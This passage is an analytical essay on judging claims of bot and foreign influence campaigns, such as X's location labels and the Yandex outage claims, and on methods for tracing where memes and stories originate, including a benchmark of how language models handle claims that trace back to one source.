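The vendors have a commercial interest in high numbers. In its article, PeakMetrics tells companies that traditional monitoring tools are no longer enough, and Cyabra's advises them to consider "partnerships with authenticity detection services". That doesn't make the figures wrong, and in later work on retail boycotts Cyabra sensibly warns against treating a boycott as purely organic or purely manufactured. A customer who pays to learn whether its critics are real has good reason to ask for the error rate first.

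In December 2025, Rolling Stone reported a similar claim about Taylor Swift from the start-up GUDEA, which had examined about 24,000 posts by 18,000 accounts concerning her new album. Some of the posts accused her of using Nazi imagery. GUDEA found that 3.77% of the accounts drove 28% of the conversation. If "conversation" means posts, about 680 accounts wrote 6,700 of them, or ten each in two weeks, which a keen fan or a determined critic could do. GUDEA also found that some of the same accounts had attacked the actress Blake Lively. This is better evidence of coordination, though people who follow one celebrity feud tend to follow others.

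### What a country label shows

In November 2025 X added a page to millions of profiles showing the country or region where the account is based and which country's app store the user's app came from. X infers the location largely from the IP addresses the account connects through.

X acknowledged that the labels could be wrong. Nikita Bier, then its head of product, admitted to "a few rough edges" at the launch. X soon removed a field showing where users had created their accounts, because the data for older accounts were unreliable. X warns on the page that recent travel can affect the label, and it marks some accounts whose holders may be using a VPN to hide their location. X can recognise many commercial VPNs, but a private server that one operator rents abroad is harder to detect.

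Users immediately began looking for impostors and found popular pro-Trump accounts with labels such as Nigeria, Bangladesh and Eastern Europe. Some concluded that foreign governments were running them. Others accused the journalist Motasem Dalloul of pretending to report from Gaza, because his account was labeled Poland. He replied with a video of himself in Gaza. People there often connect through foreign mobile services, which can route their traffic through another country.

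A correct label can be good evidence of deception. If an account claims to belong to a mother in Texas but has connected only from Dhaka for two years, the biography is probably false. But when impostors are rare, most foreign labels can be wrong even if X mislabels few Americans. Suppose that a million Americans post about politics alongside 2,000 foreigners posing as Americans, and that X labels 1% of the Americans and 80% of the impostors as foreign. X would then label 10,000 real Americans and 1,600 impostors as foreign, so about six in seven of those labels would be wrong.

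The label is much weaker evidence of who runs the account. A person in Lagos who runs a pro-Trump account may work for a government or a marketing firm, or may want the money that X pays popular accounts. An American label does not rule out a foreign operator either, since the Social Design Agency, the Russian contractor behind Doppelganger, planned to use American servers. DiResta (2026) recalls in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* that even Twitter's private records sometimes placed a network in China without establishing who ran it.

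### Did Russian accounts stop when Yandex did?

In October 2026 people on social media tried to locate accounts by a different method. Ukrainian drones hit three data centres of Yandex, often called "Russia's Google", in Sasovo on 8 October, the Kaluga region on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. Soon many users believed that accounts supporting the German party AfD, Donald Trump's MAGA movement and the British party Reform UK had fallen silent, and they inferred that Russian bots had been running on Yandex's servers. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy told a conference in Warsaw the next day that there was less hate online "because there were fewer bots", according to *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence* (Allnutt, 2026).

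An outage can be useful evidence if an investigator already has a list of suspect accounts, knows how much they normally post, and can compare them with accounts that should not be affected. If the suspect accounts stop posting when the servers go down and resume when the servers come back, the accounts probably depend on those servers. Even then, the outage would identify only a hosting company, which also serves ordinary customers.

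The viral posts had none of this. They relied mainly on a chart from Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, showing that automated traffic from Yandex's network had fallen to 0.4% of its recent peak. The fall was real, but it mostly reflected Yandex's search crawler, which reads web pages to index them. ReputatioLab's *Yandex touché* (2026) reports that automated requests normally make up 99.6% of the web-page traffic from Yandex's network. Holnburger's *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?* (2026) distinguishes these "bots" from social network accounts that imitate people, which Cloudflare can hardly measure.

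A second chart showed activity around the AfD falling by 30% and then 56%. ReputatioLab traced the chart to a Chinese forum, where it had appeared without an author or data on the morning of 11 October. That afternoon a Czech member of the European Parliament, Tomáš Zdechovský, posted it on X, adding that it was telling "if confirmed". Le Parisien repeated the claim the next day.

Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* tested the claims within two days of the last strike. Graphika is a commercial company too, but it published its counts for the AfD and their normal variation. It was already tracking the political communities named in the posts, so it could compare the Sunday of the third strike with the previous Sunday.

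| AfD-related communities | 4 October | 11 October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active accounts | 1,037 | 1,022 | −1% |
| Posts | 42,040 | 40,365 | −4% |

A fall of 56% would have left about 18,500 posts. Over the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38%, so a 4% dip was not unusual. Graphika also checked public counts from Reddit and found that none of the communities named in the claims had lost its active accounts or heaviest posters. One post with 674,000 views placed Reform UK's logo beside the Cloudflare chart, which contains no data about the party.

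This test rules out the collapse that people described, but it could have missed a small effect. If 50 of the 1,037 accounts had been Russian bots of average activity and all had stopped, the number of posts would have fallen by only about 5%. A small effect would be easier to detect by following accounts that investigators had already linked to Russia. *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the monitoring company LetsData did this, and that the networks it tracked kept their usual weekly rhythm.

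Two Ukrainian studies did find declines. The Center for Countering Disinformation, a Ukrainian government body, examined suspicious Facebook and Telegram accounts discussing 26 topics on the Ukrainian internet. Their posts fell by 83.6% on 8 October and by 42.6% on 12 October, according to *На що вплинули удари по дата-центрах російського Яндексу*, published by the Ukrainian site Texty. The center saw no new sharp fall after the strike in Kaluga, which only damaged the data facility there, while the other two strikes completely shut down the facilities they hit.

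That pattern is suggestive, and it does not contradict Graphika's findings about Western communities, since Graphika saw its clearest declines in Russian-speaking spaces. But the Ukrainian study covered only 6 to 12 October, which gives a baseline of just two days before the first strike. The outages also disrupted the Russian mobile operator MegaFon, so real people may have posted less. In Kyiv, Russian strikes on data centres had cut off about 100,000 households since late September, which could also have affected Ukrainian discussions. Comparing the suspicious accounts with ordinary ones posting on the same topics would help separate these causes.

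The other study, by the Ukrainian group CAT-UA, tracked five topics and found that pro-Kremlin messaging on three of them fell on both 8 and 11 October. Vivdych's later report, *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?*, calls the signs indirect. If each topic were equally likely to rise or fall on any day, independently of the others, at least three of the five would fall on both days about 10% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence unless the falls were unusually large.

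DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, points out that much of the popular support for the claim came from people who felt that social media had become more pleasant. Experts quoted in Combs (2026), *Russian bots and influence operations 'weren't disrupted by Ukraine strikes'*, thought that people had begun to "see what they wanted to see". Heer (2026), in *Evidence Does Not Show Decreased Russian Propaganda After Ukrainian Strikes*, worries that blaming foreign campaigns distracts from platforms that reward hostility and from the many abusive users who are not foreign. The claim was also unfair to real AfD, MAGA and Reform UK supporters, since anyone who posted less that weekend could look like a Russian bot.

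### X's 200,000 Chinese accounts

X can check its own users far better than Graphika can, but it tells the public less than it used to. On 27 August 2026 it announced finding a bot farm of about 200,000 "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts". About 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, including electricity prices and the strain data centres put on the grid. Nitzberg's (2026) headline, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, refers to those 200.

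According to the Epoch Times article *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* (Zhang, 2026), X did not say what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. They may have had nothing to do with American politics. In January, Bier had said that the Chinese government used a pool of 5 to 10 million old accounts to flood X's search results with pornography during unrest, so that people in China could not find news.

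X's wording was more careful than much of the reaction. TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026) reports that X called the accounts "suspected" Chinese and said the 200 had posted in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate". Many Americans already shared these worries about data centres, so the announcement is not evidence that China created the opposition. X's owner, Elon Musk, also builds AI data centres, which gives him a stake in the debate.

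Outsiders can examine any posts they can identify and compare the announcement with earlier Chinese campaigns. In 2019, for example, Twitter reported 936 core accounts and about 200,000 more in a spam network aimed at Hong Kong's protesters. But without X's records, outsiders cannot confirm that the new accounts operated from China or that the 200 belonged to the same network as the rest.

Platforms used to allow more checking. DiResta says they often gave data on removed accounts to independent researchers, whose findings did not always support the platform's claims. In October 2022 Twitter shared data on six networks that it had linked to China and Iran and that had targeted the US midterm elections. The researchers found that 592,333 of the 705,864 tweets (84%) had no likes. They could count likes without knowing who ran the accounts, and the result showed that a large network could have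 very little audience. X's announcement gave no comparable figure for the 200 accounts posting about data centres.

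## Tracing a meme or a claim to its first source

Source tracing means inferring from timestamps, links or wording where an idea first appeared. PeakMetrics did a simple version of this when it looked for the first large accounts to call Cracker Barrel's new logo "woke".

The "source" of an idea can mean its earliest known appearance, whatever caused its later spread, or an author with some purpose. These can point to different people. Suppose a student posts a joke about a politician to 12 followers, who ignore it. The next day a television host who has never seen the post makes the same joke, and millions repeat it. The student's post is the earliest known appearance, but the host caused the spread, and no one can tell from the timestamps what either intended.

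### Five communities and 160 million images

In *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities*, Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2018) tried to measure how picture memes move around the web. They collected 160 million images from 2.6 billion posts made between July 2016 and July 2017 on Twitter, Reddit, the lightly moderated social network Gab, and /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan. They treated The_Donald, a Reddit forum for supporters of Donald Trump, as a fifth community.

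They first turned each image into a perceptual hash, a 64-bit fingerprint. A perceptual hash changes only slightly when someone resizes or lightly edits the picture, unlike the hashes that find exact copies of a text. They counted two images as variants if their hashes differed by at most eight bits. Clustering software then grouped the images from /pol/, The_Donald and Gab, leaving out about two-thirds of them, probably mostly one-off pictures.

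To identify the memes, the team compared the most typical image in each group with the galleries of Know Your Meme, an online encyclopaedia. They named about 12,600 groups this way, then searched Twitter and the rest of Reddit for matching images. Three of the researchers checked 200 of the named groups by hand and judged 89% of the names correct.

They then fitted a separate Hawkes process to each group. In this model, each community posts a meme at some background rate, and every post temporarily raises the rate of further posts, both in its own community and in the others. For Reddit, the rate at any moment is:

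Reddit's background rate + sum over earlier posts of (weight from that post's community to Reddit × g(time since that post))

The weight from Twitter to Reddit is the average number of extra Reddit posts that one tweet causes, so a weight of 1.2 means that 100 tweets cause about 120 extra posts. The function g describes how this effect is spread over time, and the effect typically fades.

The model uses these rates to calculate the probability that each source caused a post. Suppose that when a meme appears on Reddit, the background rate is 0.2 posts an hour, an earlier post on /pol/ adds 0.6, and an earlier tweet adds 0.2. The /pol/ post then has a 60% chance of being the direct cause, and the other two have a 20% chance each. If the model had already attributed half of the tweet to /pol/, it adds half of the tweet's 20% to /pol/'s 60%, giving a 70% probability that /pol/ is the root cause.

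Adding up these probabilities over all the groups gave the following results. The last column multiplies the previous two.

| Community | Meme posts in the data | Posts caused elsewhere, per 100 | Posts caused elsewhere, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| /pol/ | 1,574,045 | 4.4 | 69,000 |
| Twitter | 865,885 | 5.0 | 43,000 |
| Reddit without The_Donald | 581,803 | 12.3 | 72,000 |
| The_Donald | 81,924 | 46.1 | 38,000 |
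| Gab | 44,918 | 9.1 | 4,000 |

The_Donald was by far the most efficient at spreading memes. /pol/ was the least efficient, but it posted so many that it was the largest outside influence on Gab, The_Donald and the rest of Reddit. Zannettou and colleagues' percentages show that the rest of Reddit caused slightly more posts elsewhere than /pol/ did and was the largest outside influence on Twitter, although they call /pol/ the most influential community in raw terms.

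Despite the paper's title, its model could not determine where people first created memes, a question the paper left to future work. The model attributed about 91% of the meme posts on Twitter to Twitter itself. But that share includes memes copied from sites outside the study, because the model's background rate does not separate them from new memes. The model included neither YouTube nor Tumblr, which Know Your Meme named as the origins of 21% and 8% of its entries.

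The selection of memes also favoured the fringe communities. A meme entered the data only if several similar images had appeared on /pol/, The_Donald or Gab. A meme that went from Twitter to Reddit without reaching any of those three would not have counted towards Twitter's influence.

### The posts that nobody collected

The Twitter data came from a public stream containing only 1% of tweets, which makes it hard to know who posted a meme first. Suppose a system sees a random 30% of the posts about a claim. The true first post is as likely to be in the sample as any other, so the earliest post the system sees is the true first one only 30% of the time. If the claim has many posts, the average number of earlier posts that the system misses is:

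(1 − 0.3) / 0.3 ≈ 2.3

A random sample of 30% of posts misses at least the first five in about 17% of cases (0.7 to the fifth power). In a 1% sample, the earliest post is the true first one only 1% of the time, and on average 99 earlier posts are missing. Missing even two or three posts can matter a lot, because an idea may circulate slowly for months before it spreads widely.

Uneven coverage is worse, because it shifts the apparent origin towards the sites with the most complete data. Zannettou and colleagues had a public archive of /pol/, but only 1% of tweets. If people tweeted an image 20 times before somebody posted it on /pol/, there is an 82% chance that the sample would include none of those tweets (0.99 to the 20th power). /pol/ would then look like the origin. This may partly explain why Twitter seemed to have less influence than Reddit. The team tentatively attributed that difference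 to Twitter users posting less original content.

Gaps in real data are seldom random either. A system that cannot read private chat groups misses every idea that starts in one, and the formula above cannot correct for that.

Morina and Bernstein (2022), in *A Web-Scale Analysis of the Community Origins of Image Memes*, tried to solve the problem by covering nearly all of the public, English-language web. They started from communities known for memes, used reverse image search to find other sites with the same pictures, and repeated this until they stopped finding new sites. They then recorded 906,481 meme images over one month, excluding memes that had appeared online before.

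The 10% of communities most central to the web's network of links originated the memes behind 62% of all spread between communities. After accounting for community size and activity, Morina and Bernstein found that memes from central communities were more likely to spread at all, but those that did spread travelled less far. When they repeated the analysis within Reddit alone, both relationships reversed. A researcher with only Reddit's data could therefore analyze it correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the web.

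The study's sensitivity analysis suggested that the main result would hold even if the data lacked many memes from private or unobserved communities. That makes the overall pattern more credible, but it doesn't establish the origin of any particular meme. If a group of friends made a picture in a private chat and one of them posted it on a large public site, the study would identify that site as the source.

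### Working backwards through a complete map

Even an investigator who can see the whole network may be unable to find the source if the posts have no usable times. *Rumors in a Network* (Shah and Zaman, 2009) studies an idealised version of this problem. One person starts a rumour in an infinite network without loops (a tree), where everyone has the same number of links. The rumour crosses each link after an independent, exponentially distributed delay with the same average for every link, and nobody forgets it. The investigator can see who has heard the rumour and how they are connected, but not when they heard it.

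The best guess in this setting is the person from whom the rumour could have spread in the largest number of different orders. Shah and Zaman call this number rumour centrality. For a candidate v in a group of N people who have heard the rumour, it is:

R(v) = N! / (product of the sizes of all the subtrees)

If v started the rumour, each person's subtree is that person plus everyone the rumour could have reached only through them. Suppose Ann is linked to Bob, Bob is linked to Cy, and all three have heard the rumour. If Bob started it, the subtree sizes are 3, 1 and 1, so R is 6/3, or 2, because either Ann or Cy could have heard it next. If Ann started it, the sizes are 3, 2 and 1, so R is 6/6, or 1. Bob is therefore twice as likely as Ann to be the source.

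In a large tree where everyone has three links, this method finds the true source 25% of the time. *Finding Rumor Sources on Random Trees* (Shah and Zaman, 2011) gives the success rate for any number of links per person. The rate rises with the number of links but never exceeds 1 − ln 2, about 31%. No other method could do better under these assumptions, because this one always picks the most likely candidate.

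Even when the method names the wrong person, it usually comes close to the source. If everyone has three links, Shah and Zaman's formula gives the first and second people to hear the rumour the same 25% chance of being named as its source. In 81% of cases, the method names one of the first four people to hear it. *On the Distance Between the Rumor Source and Its Optimal Estimate* (2019) adds that the true source is very probably within three links of the estimate. That narrows the search to at most 22 people if everyone has three links, but to as many as 990,101 if everyone has 100.

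These percentages aren't error rates for real platforms. Most posts have timestamps, which would show who posted first if the record were complete. The success rate also depends on the shape of the network. It falls to zero if the network is one long line, but approaches 100% in certain networks that grow more slowly than those above. *Rooting out the Rumor Culprit from Suspects* (2013) shows that a list of suspects makes a correct answer more likely, especially when the suspects are far apart in the network. In practice, a rumour may also have several independent sources or reach people by telephone, which makes the problem harder.

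### Influence or like minds

Knowing who posted first is not enough to establish why others posted later. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate this with two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Ian may have copied Joey. They may have become friends because they both enjoy jumping off bridges, or because they both like roller coasters, in which case thrill-seeking could explain both the friendship and the jumping. They may also have jumped because the bridge was collapsing.

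Friends tend to resemble each other, which is called homophily. If a hidden trait affects both whom people befriend and what they do, one friend's earlier behaviour will help predict the other's later behaviour even if neither has influenced the other. Shalizi and Thomas prove that observational data cannot then separate influence from similarity without strong assumptions. More data of the same kind would not help, because both explanations can produce the same observations.

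Influence isn't proven either when followers' behaviour tracks that of the people they follow, but not the other way round. Shalizi and Thomas found this one-sided pattern in a simulated network without any influence. This matters for the Hawkes study because users of /pol/ and The_Donald had similar politics and humour. If users of /pol/ just reacted to events faster, their head start could appear in the model as influence on The_Donald.

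Researchers can better distinguish copying from similar behavior caused by shared traits if they measure the relevant traits or can intervene. If two friends, Joey and Ian, are about to jump off a bridge, restraining Joey will stop Ian only if Ian would have copied him. Similarly, if moderators closed a forum for randomly chosen weeks and its usual memes became rarer elsewhere in those weeks, that would be good evidence that the forum had been spreading them.

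### News events and repeated inventions

A news event can make several communities post the same thing without any of them copying another. For example, Zannettou and colleagues tracked a meme about the second presidential debate of 2016, which people in every community could watch on television. Their model uses a single background rate for each community and meme, so it can represent a steady flow of posts prompted by outside sources but not a sudden burst. It therefore tends to attribute a burst to the posts just before it, and so to whichever community reacted first.

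Statisticians who work on Hawkes processes recognise this problem. *Common Drivers in Sparsely Interacting Hawkes Processes* (2025) notes that analysts who ignore a common driver cannot interpret the links between communities as causal. Zannettou and colleagues had been more confident, writing that their approach allowed them "to assess the causality of events". *Causal Structure Learning in Hawkes Processes with Complex Latent Confounder Networks* (2025) partly addresses the problem by giving conditions under which analysts can infer hidden causes from their visible effects. Analysts would still have to check that a real collection of memes meets those conditions.

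People also invent the same thing independently, more often than most people would expect. Suppose a million people watch a politician trip, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of posting the same pun within the hour. On average, ten of them will post it, and the chance that at least two do is above 99.9%. A system that traced the later puns to the first would record copying that never happened.

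Small accidental details help distinguish copying from independent invention. Two people can easily choose the same news photograph, but they are much less likely to crop it identically and make the same spelling mistake in the caption. Perceptual hashing discards some of this evidence because it treats slightly different images as the same. Zannettou and colleagues also grouped very different pictures under a single meme, including some of a cartoon frog in a Nazi officer's cap. Finding the first drawing of the frog would not show what the person who added the cap intended.

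### Following stories between websites

The largest current systems trace stories rather than pictures. For *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives*, Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric (2025) collected 29 million articles published by 4,076 news sites between January 2022 and July 2023. They divided the articles into passages of at most 100 words, matched these by meaning using embeddings, and found 146,212 stories.

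The NETINF algorithm infers who copied whom from the dates on which sites published each story. It assumes that each site got the story from exactly one other site, and looks for the network of copying that best explains the dates. If two sites report the same television interview a day apart, the algorithm may treat the second report as a copy of the first, because the interview itself is not in the data.

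Hanley and colleagues tested how well the system recognised stories. On a standard set of article pairs, it reached an F1 of 0.793 at judging whether both articles covered the same story. In 30 of the system's own clusters, 99.3% of the passages belonged in their cluster. The second figure measures only precision, so the system could still have missed the earliest passage. Neither test measures whether one site copied another.

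The network revealed a group of sites that looked like local newspapers but all belonged to one company, Metric Media. Their common ownership is good evidence that the system found a real group. But the head office could have sent the same article to all of them, in which case none would have copied it from another.

Coverage again affects what such a system can find. An earlier system, *Specious Sites* (2023), tracked only unreliable news sites, and Hanley and colleagues write that it often found less popular sites playing an outsized role. After they added reliable and mixed sites, those two groups had the most influence on which stories other sites covered. The first result may be correct among unreliable sites, but only the second study could have detected an unreliable site taking a story from a mainstream newspaper.

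*Cross-Platform Narrative Prediction* (2025) follows claims between social media platforms and reports 2,943 "migrations". Two people checked random posts and judged 91.5% of the groupings by narrative to be correct. This supports the finding that a narrative appeared on both platforms, but users of the second platform could have picked it up from a speech or a newspaper rather than from the first.

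Analysts of financial news face the same problem. *Say, Echo, Do* (2026) combines a Hawkes process with embeddings to estimate whether each article is fresh news or an echo of an earlier one. An article counts as a likely echo if it appears soon after another and has a similar meaning. If the estimated rate of such echoes at that moment is four times the rate of similar fresh news, the article has an 80% chance of being an echo. But if two reporters summarise the same central bank announcement ten minutes apart, the second article would also look like an echo, even if its writer never saw the first.

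Companies sell this kind of tracking as "narrative intelligence". Alethea, for example, lists "narrative threat intelligence" among the subjects of Sadeghi's article *How disinformation reaches AI chatbots*. A customer who wants to know where a story began should ask how often the product identifies the correct origin in cases where it is already documented. A percentage of suspected bots doesn't measure this, and neither does a list of the first accounts with many followers, since the story may have started with someone who had few.

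### Asking a language model where a claim came from

Language models can read the pages that repeat a claim and follow their references, so they could automate much of a fact-checker's work. But they must also recognise when many pages depend on a single source. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested twelve models on this, giving each one five pages about something fictional so that the answer could not come from its training data. In one case, the pages all give 1204 as the founding date of a place called Veramoor, but they trace back to an anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing.

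Seven of the twelve models presented between 29% and 96% of such claims as established facts. The other five (GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models) did so at most 5% of the time. They also accepted between 79% and 100% of the comparison claims, which were supported by at least two independent primary records, so they did not simply reject every claim.

However, two of the five models, the smaller Claude models Haiku and Sonnet, had apparently been reacting to the original post's admission that it was a guess. When Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral style and changed only which pages cited which, these two accepted most of the claims with a single origin. Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus sharply distinguished one shared origin from two independent ones.

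A model can correctly judge a source to be weak without that judgement affecting the final answer. When asked directly, GPT-4o correctly identified 97 of the 100 weak origins. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 answers described the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's verdict on the source reduced this to three. Developers can therefore prevent many errors by passing on the judgement about the source as a separate field.

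The test was easier than real tracing in one important way, because the models received all the relevant pages, including the original, with the citations visible. On the web, a page may copy a claim without naming its source, and the original may be gone. The results measure only how well a model reads a chain of sources it has been given.

A model searching for a claim's first source also has to avoid favouring well-known pages, which may be repeating the claim from an obscure page. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 models in 670,000 trials and found that a source's popularity changed the models' answers more than its reliability did, although both effects were small.

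*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues) avoids the problem of missing posts by searching a language model's entire training data for passages that match the model's output word for word. But a match does not prove that the model learned the phrase from that document, especially if many others contain it, and the search would miss a source that the model had paraphrased.

*Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, makes the most ambitious proposal: a tool that would let readers click on any claim to see the chain of citations and data behind it, with a reliability score for each link. The software would break documents into single claims, follow their references and estimate uncited connections. The design is untested. Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle, but warns that errors could accumulate as models build on each other's answers. If each step were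 right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of ten steps would be entirely right only about 60% of the time.

Following written citations seems achievable, and it would be useful even if the rest of the plan failed. Estimating the other connections is much riskier, because a system has to distinguish copying from independent invention and common causes. Readers should be able to see which links come from citations and which are guesses. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in language-model systems, notes that a cited page may not support the claim it is cited for. It also describes reliably tracing information through paraphrases and summaries as an open problem.

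### What a tracing system can justifiably report

A system can confidently report the earliest sighting if it gives the time and a link or an archived copy. It should call this the earliest copy found, not the origin, and list what it searched. For example, it might report that the earliest copy it found was a Reddit post from 3 May, and that it had searched a full archive of public Reddit posts, 1% of tweets and no private groups. Readers could then see that an earlier copy might well have appeared on Twitter.

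A claim about what caused the later spread needs evidence beyond the order of posts, such as a link back to the earlier post, a distinctive error that both posts share, or a person who says where they saw it. Without such evidence, the system should name the other likely explanations. If 40 accounts posted the same slogan an hour after a televised speech, the system should include the speech even if the software never processed the broadcast. Claims about the author's intentions require evidence about the author, such as messages or drafts, so a system that has only public posts should usually leave that question open.

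Any probabilities a tracing system gives should be calibrated, so that about 80 of every 100 answers given with 80% confidence are right. Developers can test this by taking a nearly complete archive, hiding part of it, and checking how often the system identifies the true first post. Hiding only random posts would make the test too easy, so they should also hide whole forums and the earliest days of a story. To test whether the system can tell who copied whom, they need documented cases, including some in which nobody copied anyone.

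The system also has to be able to return "unknown" as a result. Know Your Meme's volunteers and moderators research memes one at a time, yet they had left the origin of 28% of them unknown when Zannettou and colleagues collected the data.
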